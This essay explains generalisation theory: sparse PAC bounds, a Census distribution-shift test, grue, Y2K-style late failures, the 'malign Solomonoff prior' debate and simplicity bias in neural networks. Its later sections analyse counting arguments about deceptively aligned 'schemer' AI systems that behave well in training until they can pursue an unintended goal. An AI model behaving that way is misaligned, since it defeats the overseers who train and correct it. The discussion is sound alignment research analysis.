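The theorem builds on a 1989 result by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, which is easiest to understand for a finite list of N rules. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases fits m independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule on the list fits them all is therefore less than N e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

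m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With one rule and δ = 0.05, this is the rule of three, m ≥ 3/ε. With a million rules it is about 17/ε.

Many families of rules are infinite, so Blumer and colleagues measured their size by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "1 if the temperature is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single reading either label, but they can never label a lower reading 1 and a higher one 0. The classic bound is

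m ≥ C × (VC dimension / ε) × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant. If the true rule is in the family and we have this many independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family that fits them all errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar bound for sparse rules:

m ≥ C × ((d + k log n) / ε) × log(1/(δε))

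Here

- n is the number of features;
- k is the largest number of features a rule may use;
- d is the VC dimension of the available rules once we have fixed which k features they use;
- ε, δ and C have the same roles as before.

The term k log n accounts for not knowing which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features from n, and the logarithm of that number is k log n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million only doubles the term.

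In return, the guarantee covers many test distributions besides the training distribution. Let A be the set of features that either the true rule f or the learned rule h uses. Then h errs on at most a fraction ε of cases from any test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint probabilities as in training. All other features can change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training. This holds because whether h and f disagree on a case depends only on the features in A, so if those have the same joint probabilities, the rules disagree equally often in training and in the test.

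A learner can fail even when the distributions agree on every feature that the true rule uses. If both have the same mix of cats and dogs, but every test photograph has a yellow pixel, a learner that chose x ⊕ y gets every test photograph wrong. Its rule uses the pixel, so A includes y, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

This sparse bound can cover forecasts past T, unlike a bound that requires the whole distributions to overlap. If neither f nor h uses the date, the date doesn't belong to A, and the bound covers all later times. But if the colour of emeralds does change at T, f uses the date and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore still needs the assumption that the truth doesn't depend on the date.

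### A test on income data

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on 2024 survey data from the US Census. They trained models on people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features normally used for this task.

The models were logistic regressions with a penalty on the total size of their weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty let the models use more columns. The table gives some of the results, averaged over five runs. Accuracy is the average of two figures, the accuracy on people above the income line and the accuracy on people below it.

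| Columns used | Californians held back from training | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the models went from using 102 columns to 702, their accuracy fell by more than nine points in Texas but barely changed for the held-out Californians, so testing only within California would not have revealed the drop. The denser models also used columns whose frequencies differed more between the states, which fits the theory.

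Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association, not a test of the theorem's condition. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns joint probabilities, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The number of columns may also not fully explain the result, since the last two rows differ by only 30 columns but by more than five points in Texas. A weaker penalty allows larger weights as well as more columns, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

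### Who chooses the features

Sparsity depends on which features the learner starts with. Suppose we replace e with a feature e′ that equals e before T and 1 − e from T onwards. The grue rule is then just e′, while the green rule requires both e′ and the time. Given these inputs, a learner that favors sparse rules will choose grue. This is Goodman's symmetry, and the same difficulty arises with program length, which depends on the computer.

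Aaronson and colleagues answer it by assuming that the world reaches us through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is a reasonable claim about sensors, since a camera can record colour without a clock, while an instrument that reported e′ would need one. Scorzato's requirement that a direct measurement give one connected range of values would exclude e′ for a similar reason. But learners often receive data that someone has already processed. If a statistical office changes what occupation code 12 stands for in some year, the column of codes behaves like e′.

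Aaronson and colleagues include sapphires in their examples, but in Goodman's story people have examined only emeralds. With only emeralds in the data, the rule "green before T, blue afterwards" fits using the time alone, so it is as sparse as the rule that uses only e. Sparsity can still favour "always green", which uses no features, and it favours "always starts" for the pump in the same way.

In real photographs, no single pixel records whether the animal is a cat, so the correct rule must use many. If it uses 5,000 pixels and its rival uses 5,001, a preference for rules that use fewer pixels barely distinguishes them. Neural networks also often begin by mixing their inputs, so the number of features a rule uses can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

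To deal with arbitrary coordinates, Aaronson and colleagues define a k-subspace junta, a rule of the form

f(x) = g(Wx)

where x is the list of n inputs, W is a table of numbers that combines them into k weighted sums, and g turns those sums into an answer. A rule based on the average brightness of 1,000 pixels uses 1,000 features but only one weighted sum. Rotating the coordinates changes the number of features but not the number of sums needed. The guarantee carries over if the training and test distributions agree on the combinations of inputs that f and h use.

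This version needs more data and tighter limits on g. If g can be any function, the VC dimension is infinite and the bound is useless. The VC dimension can be infinite even when g is fixed, for example when g is a square wave alternating between 0 and 1 and we can choose the weights freely. Aaronson and colleagues get a finite bound by building g from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, but this bound has a term of order kn in place of k log n. For n = 1,000,000 pixels and k = 10, k log n is about 138 and kn is 10,000,000.

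Subspace juntas handle rotations and other linear changes of coordinates, but grue is not one of these. If z is 0 before T and 1 afterwards, then

e′ = e + z − 2ez

and the product ez cannot come from a weighted sum. The basis-independent version therefore gives no reason to start from e rather than e′.

It also weakens the original case against the bad rules. For values of 0 and 1, x ⊕ y is 1 exactly when x + y = 1, so the rival classifier needs only one weighted sum, as the correct one does. The same method works for grue over any limited period. Suppose we number 3,000 stones in the order we examine them, and the colours switch after stone 1,500. With s = t + 3,000e, the grue rule gives green exactly when s is above 1,500 and at most 4,500.

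The theorem still holds, because a learner that chose either of these rules would be using the pixel or the date, and the distributions would not match. But preferring fewer weighted sums no longer selects the good rule. We could add a preference for fewer cut-off points, since the green rule needs one and this version of the grue rule needs two. This preference is a further inductive bias, and it favours the green rule only if we start from e rather than e′.

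### Other ways to connect training and test

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes the whole field as a search for assumptions, because the problem has no solution without them. A useful assumption must be approximately true in real problems and strong enough to improve predictions.

Research on domain adaptation, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues began in 2006, assumes that the two distributions look similar to every rule the learner might consider. In its usual form, the bound is

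test error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ

D is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in the family, between how often the two disagree in training and how often they disagree in the test. λ is the lowest total of training and test error that any single rule in the family achieves, so it is small only if one rule works well in both settings.

In the photograph example, x and x ⊕ y never disagree in training and always disagree when the pixel is yellow. D is therefore 1, and the bound allows any test error, even for a learner that has chosen the correct rule. A family that includes threshold predictors has the same problem. Aaronson and colleagues avoid it by considering only the features used by the learned rule and the best rule. When no rule is perfect, their limit on the test error is

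(opt + λ)/r + ε

where opt is the lowest training error in the family and r measures how far the distributions overlap on those features. With opt = 2% and λ = 5%, the limit is 7% plus ε for a perfect match, but 70% plus ε for r = 0.1.

Domain adaptation is practical when researchers already have unlabelled test cases from which to estimate D, such as photographs from the hospital where they will use a system. They cannot estimate D this way for a change at T, because nobody has cases from after T.

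Another approach uses training data from several environments. Arjovsky's method, invariant risk minimisation, searches for a representation of the data for which the same predictor is best in every environment. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell water birds from land birds using photographs from two nature reserves. Water is in the background for 95% of the water birds in one reserve and 70% in the other. The background is a better clue in one reserve than in the other, but foot shape has the same relationship to the type of bird in both, so the method should keep foot shape in the representation and discard the background.

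Comparing environments works only if the misleading feature varied during training and the features that were reliable then remain reliable. If the top-left pixel is red in every environment, comparing them cannot identify a rule that depends on it. Likewise, comparing environments observed before T cannot distinguish a threshold predictor from the continuing rule, because the two agree in all of them.

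Ebtekar and colleagues question whether a classifier that relies on the background has made a mistake, since relying on the background may be the best inference from its data. They suggest comparing the classifier with their ideal predictor, M^q. If M^q would avoid the classifier's errors, a better algorithm might too. If not, researchers should work out what extra information leads people to a better answer and give it to the learner. Nobody can run M^q, so in practice this comparison relies on estimates.

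An owner whose pump has made 1,000 starts could get the extra information from other mines, where some older pumps of the same model have made 2,000. If the risk of failure depends on the number of starts and not on the date, those pumps show what happens after the 1,500th start. But no pump has been observed beyond the present, so the older pumps can't show whether something will change next year.

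## When the simplest rule that fits is one that fails later

Under Solomonoff's prior, a threshold predictor usually has less weight than a short continuing rule because its program adds a switch to that rule and has to specify T. But sometimes the program that fails later is the shorter one. This happens when the true rule contains a complication that has not yet appeared in the record. It may also happen when the shortest program that fits the record produces its answers indirectly.

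### Complications the record has not shown

For decades, many programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, such a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. In 2000, the same calculation gave 0 − 60 = −60. For people born after 1899, the two-digit program had agreed with a four-digit one on every date up to the end of 1999. It was also shorter and stored two fewer characters per date.

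This is consistent with the earlier proof about switching, which sets a minimum only for the combined length of the two programs. Either may be the longer one. In the pump example, the program that switches is longer, but in the date example, the programs that kept working were longer. Nobody had to write the number 2000 into the two-digit programs, because their failure date followed from the size of the date field.

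Leap years show that adding complexity is no safeguard either. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Someone who had seen only the calendars for 1901 to 1999 could have chosen any of three rules:

| Rule for leap years | 2000 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | right | wrong |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | wrong | right |
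| The full rule | right | right |

The shortest rule beat the next shortest in 2000 and will lose to it in 2100.

A simple rule can also go wrong gradually. Suppose a population starts at 1 and doubles at every step. A second population starts in the same way but levels off at 1,000,000, so that after t steps its size is

1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 2^(−t))

| Step | Doubling | Levelling off | Gap |
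|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 51% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 999,070 | 99.9% |

Doubling is the simpler rule because it has no ceiling to specify. Suppose the population does level off, each count has a random error of about 1%, and describing the ceiling takes 20 extra bits. On average, the counts up to step 13 favour the true rule by less than 1 bit, so a forecaster who uses program length as a prior still prefers doubling by more than 500,000 to 1. The evidence for the true rule grows to about 10 bits by step 15 and about 37 bits by step 16, which is enough to reverse the preference when the population has reached only 6% of its ceiling. A forecaster who can keep revising will therefore drop the doubling rule early, but one who has to forecast step 20 at step 13 will be wrong by a factor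 of two. With a threshold predictor, the counts before the threshold provide no such evidence of the coming failure.

The preference for simplicity is only partly to blame for these failures. At step 13, even a forecaster who expected a ceiling could not have told from the counts whether it was a million or a billion. But the examples do show that the simplest rule that fits can still fail late. To find out whether it will, we need information from outside the record, such as the population's food supply or the width of the date field, which a programmer reading the code in 1985 could have used to predict exactly when the program would fail.

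### Detours

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses an invented programming language to show that the shortest way to write a program can be an indirect one. The language is like Python, except that we have to type every letter of code ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. In the new language, exec takes 40 characters, but the code inside its quotation marks has its normal length. If we ignore punctuation, a program of 100 letters takes 1,000 characters written directly and 140 with exec. Using exec is shorter for any program with at least five letters. If the new language had safety checks that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

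In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior has a similar weakness. The shortest program that fits our data may simulate another universe, whose inhabitants reproduce the data to influence what we predict next. Critics call the prior "malign" if such programs determine a substantial part of its forecasts.

Solomonoff's prior doesn't depend on running time, so a program that simulates billions of years to produce one pump's log has the same weight as a fast program of equal length. Xu thinks a whole universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth alone, because its starting state could be much simpler. The program must then find the log within the simulation, which may take many more bits. If physicists had a complete theory of our universe, including its starting state, we could at least put an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the universe.

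Some very short programs must also produce intelligent beings. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. In one suitable language, the rule takes 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16. Xu guesses that reproducing the data around an important decision would take at least a million bytes. The 16 bytes do not include those needed to pick out our data from everything else the inhabitants might send, and much of the dispute is about how many that would take. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are also a guess, which someone could confirm by finding a pattern of that size that leads to intelligent life.

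The inhabitants also need a motive. They might care about what happens in other universes, and could want to influence our decisions, such as which program we write and run next. Our own civilisation is our only evidence about how common such ambitions are, but they need not be common. Christiano points out in a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that a civilisation with a 1% probability of acting on this motive loses only about 7 bits, since 1% is roughly 1/2^7.

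The inhabitants also have to control what the program prints, but they cannot observe which part of their universe it reads. In the same discussion, a critic gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could be any of three. With 3^80 possibilities, a correct guess would take about 127 bits. Christiano replies that the inhabitants can send their message through many likely places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe. He adds that an honest program has a similar problem, because reading the data from one particular camera on Earth also takes a complicated instruction. We could investigate this premise by choosing a simple universe and comparing the instructions needed to read a camera with those needed to read a signal designed to be found.

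Finally, their program needs enough weight to compete. Xu argues that the inhabitants would concentrate on universes whose version of the prior gives the inhabitants' own universe a short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion. They would also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. This raises their weight on the chosen targets by the same factors, about 30 to 40 bits in total. Xu offers these figures as rough guesses. We can't check them because we can't observe which computers forecasters in other universes use to define the prior.

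### What the switching date costs

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly up to T and then changes need not be longer than one that never changes, because the switch need not be written into the program. The program here contains the laws of a universe, a starting state and an instruction for reading the output. The inhabitants' decision to start sending false predictions follows from these, just as the failure in 2000 followed from the two-digit date field.

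This answer works for only some records. If the true program prints "start" forever, the inhabitants' program must contain almost all the information needed to work out T, because the true program contains almost none. Hutter's estimate of the chance of a break after n successes, about 2^(−K(n)), already includes every program that predicts a break, whether or not it simulates anyone. Christiano's argument therefore does not change the earlier figures for a pump that has always started.

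The risk is greater when the true program is long, as it would be for everything a camera records over a year, because a rival program then has more opportunities to save bits. The switching date may also take few bits to specify, since anyone who already has the data can identify a moment such as "the first forecast on which a life depends" in a few words.

Suppose a rival program is 10 bits shorter than the true program, counting any bits that encode the date. Its weight is 2^10, or 1,024, times that of the true program, and the ratio stays the same as long as both fit the data. If no other program has significant weight, the predictor assigns the rival's forecast a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Even if the date takes 17 bits to encode, the rival is still 10 bits shorter overall if the rest of it is 27 bits shorter than the true program. The rival loses all its weight after its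 first wrong forecast, but someone may have already acted on that forecast.

The limit on total error allows this, because it does not restrict when errors happen. The failure just described adds about 10 bits to the log loss. If the true program is a million bits long, the limit allows about 100,000 such failures.

Collecting more data before relying on the predictor helps only against rival hypotheses that err during that time. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that attackers would presumably choose hypotheses that diverge from the truth only at late times. Such hypotheses could survive a long period of passive observation.

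The limit covers only forecasts whose outcomes the predictor later receives, so it does not restrict false answers to questions that nobody checks. It also assumes that the data come from a computable process. If an owner services the pump whenever Solomonoff's predictor forecasts a failure, the pump's record depends on a predictor that no program can compute, and the limit may not hold. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier proofs that the predictor can fail to converge on some sequences that count as random for the source that produced them. This exception matters less in practice, because such sequences have a total probability of zero for any computable source.

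### Steiner's comparison

Charlie Steiner, who began by doubting Christiano's argument, compared the lengths of the two kinds of program in 2022. An honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one observer from all similar ones. If we count the many branches of quantum mechanics, Steiner thinks the second step could easily take more than 100 million bits. Inhabitants of another universe who want to influence users of Solomonoff's prior have to pick out our universe, which might take a few hundred bits, and then one user within it. That last step takes almost no bits if only one person here ever uses the prior, but if everyone uses it, the step takes as many bits as it does for the honest program, and the inhabitants lose their advantage.

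Steiner concluded that the prior would be untrustworthy for the first important decision anyone made with it, but that this is mostly a curiosity, because nobody can compute the prior and an approximation that cannot simulate the other universe cannot be influenced by its inhabitants. This is a good reason not to worry about the ideal predictor. But anyone who argues from program length that late failure is improbable is also relying on the ideal predictor, so they cannot dismiss the problem this way.

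A further objection, from nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the inhabitants would have to understand the prior well enough to control its forecasts while using much less computing power than it takes to run it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. But no computable universe can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so the inhabitants would need some approximate way to predict what the prior's users will do. A worked example, even for a toy universe, would be strong evidence that this is possible.

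### Matolcsi's simpler argument

Matolcsi (2024) thinks, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's prior. He imagines a very intelligent machine that answers questions about the future honestly. A government asks the machine whether its president will be happier in ten years if the country goes to war with its alien neighbours or accepts their demands. War looks better by ordinary reasoning.

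The machine reasons that a decision this important happens only once in reality, but that other civilisations may simulate it millions of times, so it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. These simulators would reward acceptance of the demands by showing an approving president, so the machine forecasts that the president will approve of accepting them. This works without any simulator contacting the real machine, as long as the machine believes that the simulations exist.

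Matolcsi mainly argues that the government asked for a probability when it needed an expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies of a decision for each real one, but the real one affects a million times as much as each copy. The probability of being in a simulation is then 99.9%, but the real case accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. Someone who weighs outcomes by their importance will therefore act as if the case is real.

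*Some problems with making induction benign* is pessimistic about a similar remedy, because a forecaster would have to know which parts of the universe matter before learning anything about it, and an attacker could exploit any mistake. Matolcsi's version also needs a forecaster that gives great weight to arguments about simulations. We can check whether a particular forecaster does this by asking it for forecasts that depend on those arguments. More data about the pump or the president would not settle whether it should, because that is a dispute about how to assign probabilities to copies of an observer.

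### What changed Wyeth's mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a different reason. Wyeth thought that if a sound method of prediction concludes that we are probably in a simulation and that the simulation's owners will interfere, we should perhaps believe it, and nobody would have deceived us. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why this no longer seemed right.

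Solomonoff's prior does not include our knowledge that whatever makes our predictions is itself part of the universe. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program that correctly models our universe has to use bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The inhabitants of another universe would simulate only decision-makers, so their program can omit most of this specification. The comparison is then between the bits needed to describe their universe and the bits needed to pick out a decision-maker in ours. Wyeth does not know which is smaller.

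Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, made a stronger claim. Suppose the other universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and its inhabitants run a trillion simulations of our planet. If the program for each simulation is about as long as the program for the real planet, the simulations together have about a trillion times the real planet's weight. Wyeth does not accept this trillionfold increase. Specifying one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which is enough to cancel it. The outcome depends on whether specifying one of those simulations takes more bits than specifying our planet among all the places in our universe.

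Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. Important moments have short descriptions, and there are few short descriptions, so such moments must eventually become rare. A forecaster who sees many of them pass without interference should slowly stop expecting it. But this takes a very long time, for the same reason that a late break in a pattern takes long to rule out under Solomonoff's prior. Wei Dai adds that simulators could keep starting new simulations from an untouched copy, so their combined weight would not fall.

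The argument also requires the other universe to produce intelligent life early enough that specifying the right moment does not take too many bits. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Our own universe must be computable too. The inhabitants may also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential rivals could each act with a probability of 1%, but Wyeth doubts that they could model one another well enough to arrange this. Wyeth finds no clear logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

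### Versions with a time limit

*From SLT to AIT* proves that a version of Solomonoff's method that a computer can run keeps a limit on total error. We take all programs of N bits, give them equal weight, and stop any that exceed a fixed amount of time or memory. Simple rules still have more weight, because we can pad a short program with meaningless bits. If N is 1,000, a 100-bit program has 2^900 padded versions among the 2^1000 programs, and these make up 2^(−100) of the total weight. For every program q that stays within the limits,

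expected log loss of the mixture ≤ expected log loss of q + length of q

where both losses are totals over the whole record.

This removes the objection that the guarantee applies only to a method nobody can use, but a program can still fail late. If the best honest program within the limits has a rival 10 bits shorter, the rival has 1,024 times as much weight until it errs. A commenter on Wyeth's post made this point about programs with aims of their own, which could predict very well on average and carefully choose when to make their few errors.

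A strict time limit excludes detailed simulations of other universes, but it also excludes detailed simulations of our own, so every remaining program has to use shortcuts. The speed prior is a milder remedy that in effect adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This penalty is small even for long computations. For a simulation that takes 10^100 steps, it is only about 332 bits, or 42 bytes, far less than Xu's million.

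A rival may not need a simulation. *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests that a short, fast program could reason in general terms about what other civilisations would want. A commenter asked how the program could know which message those civilisations would send without simulating them, and Steiner raised the same problem. Writing such a program would answer the question, but nobody has done so.

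For very short programs, we can measure how often simplicity selects a rule that fails later. There are about a billion 30-bit programs, so a computer could run them all under a time limit, keep those that fit a given record, and count how many depart from the true rule afterwards. This would not test Christiano's argument, because even by Xu's guess, a program for a universe with inhabitants would be 16 bytes, or 128 bits, long, and there are about 3 × 10^38 programs of that length.

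## Whether trained networks favour rules that carry on

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so its preference for short programs matters in practice only if real learning systems share it. Neural networks are the main test case. A network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. Many different settings fit the same examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways, and may disagree on new kinds of input.

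### Counting the systems that behave well

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, worry about a kind of threshold predictor they call a deceptively aligned system, or a schemer. Such a system has a long-term goal that its trainers did not intend. It has a reason to behave well until it can pursue that goal freely, because training would change the goal if it behaved badly. Its T is the first good opportunity to stop behaving well.

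A talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), compares three kinds of system that behave perfectly in training. The first has the one goal its trainers intended. The second aims to follow one of the few sources that reliably state what they want, such as its written instructions. The third has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well as a means to it. There are far more possible systems of the third kind than of the other two, because almost any long-term goal, whether it concerns stamps or paperclips, gives a reason to behave well in training.

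*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates two versions of this counting argument. The strict version is that schemers outnumber the alternatives, so SGD will probably select one. The hazy version is only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith relies more on the hazy version, and uses an example about restaurants to show why the strict one is weak. Even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food tonight because he prefers it.

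### A count that predicts too much

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalise, when in fact trained networks do solve new problems. Few of the functions that fit the training examples are also right elsewhere, because a function that memorises the examples can do anything on other inputs. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so by the counting theorem only one in 19,999 of the functions that fit the training problems gives the right answer to any particular new one.

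Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to fit the training data while rewarding them for errors on other data. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on test examples, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5% on the test examples, even though poisoned networks lay close to the path SGD took through parameter space.

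Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability unless we know a reason to favour some. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random network" is just as ambiguous until we say what process produces it. The discussion of the post adds an example from biology. Very few of the possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give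 it legs, but evolution produced legs.

Belrose and Pope conclude that training has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of producing a schemer by accident. Their addition example does not support a figure that low. It shows that SGD avoids functions that fail on new problems of the same kind, but a threshold predictor also gets those problems right and fails only after T. Belrose and Pope also offer more direct evidence, including that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. This is a reason to expect rules that carry on, but how strong a reason depends on how large those signs are in the network's internal representation of its inputs, where a small change in the text could make a big difference.

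### Weighing rules by how many parameter settings produce them

Critics of Belrose and Pope replied that the argument should count parameter settings, not functions. A simple function typically leaves many parameters free to vary, so more settings produce it. Similarly, among time-limited programs, a short program had more weight because it had more padded versions. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are therefore "two sides of the same coin", and that a correct count predicts that networks will generalise.

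Researchers can estimate these weights by repeatedly giving a network random parameters, as they would before training it, and recording which function it computes. Over many trials, the share that produce a function f estimates its prior weight, P(f).

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an early experiment of this kind, on a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. All the functions that came up often were simple. But the researchers could not vary the strength of this bias towards simplicity much, so they could not show that it made networks generalise.

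In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used seven binary inputs. These have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions with a binary output, or about 3 × 10^38. Each function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, and they estimated its complexity, K(f), from how much a standard compression method shortens that list. Their network had ten layers of 40 units each and was of a type whose bias towards simplicity weakens as its random parameters become more spread out. They drew 100 million random settings of these parameters.

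With a narrow spread, the weights roughly followed

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

which has the same form as Solomonoff's prior. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total weight. A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K), for example, the total weight at each level would grow as 2^(0.1K), and the functions with K = 100 would together have about 1,000 times as much weight as those near K = 0. In the network with the widest spread, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many of them.

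Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks from 1,000 random starting settings on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. When the true function was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weaker bias. Both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

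These weights describe networks before training, and SGD could favour different functions. To check, the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the measured weights with the chance that functions at each level of complexity would fit the data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions SGD found. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from how parameters map to functions, at least in small networks. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern, with more test errors as the spread widened, but they were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases that training adds.

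There is also some evidence about how networks change during training. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) found that networks whose parameters can take only two values become algorithmically simpler as they learn. Restricting the parameters in this way makes it easier to estimate how compressible the networks are.

This is good evidence that networks prefer simple functions, but a function with a switch can be simple too. A list of 100 zeros followed by 28 ones is nearly as easy to describe as 128 zeros. Specifying one of about 128 places for the switch takes 7 bits, so the formula would give each such function roughly 1/128 of the weight of the function without a switch. The preference for the continuing rule is therefore real, but much weaker than the preference for either function over a typical disordered one.

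### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

In the same experiments, the network with the stronger bias usually learned a function simpler than the true one, which is the same kind of mistake programmers made when they stored years as two digits. Hubinger thinks deception could arise in a similar way. To do well in a demanding training environment, a schemer and a well-meaning system need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so the difference in complexity is mainly in their goals. If the trainers' intentions are more complicated, they take more bits to specify, but the simplest unrelated goal stays just as short, so the schemer is simpler when those intentions are complicated enough.

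Carlsmith agrees about the direction of this effect but doubts that it is large. In a rough calculation, he assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes up at most a millionth of the model's capacity. The difference between a schemer and a well-meaning system is probably smaller still, because a schemer also needs to understand what its trainers want to act accordingly. The well-meaning system needs extra parameters only to connect this understanding to its goals.

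However, even a tiny saving in capacity can matter a great deal. If each predictor is weighted by 2^(−K), a saving of 10 bits favours the schemer by about 1,000 to 1, though 10 bits is a negligible part of a trillion-parameter model. Hubinger thinks better training methods could overcome a gap of 10 bits, but that a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training. He does not know which figure is closer to the truth. Settling the dispute would mean estimating this gap in bits for a real model.

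A bias towards fast computation may favour the well-meaning system, because a schemer has the extra step of working out, from its own goal, that it should do what its trainers want. But Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a bias. In translation experiments, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to describe how a simpler solution can win even if it fits slightly worse. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

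n(L_complex − L_simple) + (λ_complex − λ_simple) ln n

L is a solution's average loss on the training examples. λ measures its complexity, and is lower when a wider range of nearby parameter settings works almost as well. Suppose the simple solution's L is 0.01 higher than the complex one's, but its λ is lower by 20. After 1,000 examples, the difference in loss contributes 10 in favour of the complex solution and the difference in complexity contributes 138 in favour of the simple one, so the simple solution is strongly favoured. The two contributions become equal only after about 20,000 examples.

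If the two solutions differ only after T, their training losses are equal and the first term is zero. The remaining term grows with n, so more data from before T increases the odds in favour of whichever solution has the lower λ. With a difference of 2 in λ, a thousandfold increase in data multiplies the odds by a million. This is consistent with the earlier result that data cannot change the odds between two rules that fit equally well, because the formula compares whole regions of parameter settings. More data rules out settings that fit slightly worse than the best one in their region, and a narrow region loses more of its weight this way. The formula does not ensure that the continuing rule has the wider region. It also describes Bayesian learning, which SGD may follow only roughly.

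### Relying on one easy feature

Hubinger gives a simple example of how this bias can favour one feature over another. A network learns to distinguish blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with their colours swapped. It classifies them by colour, although shape would have worked equally well in training.

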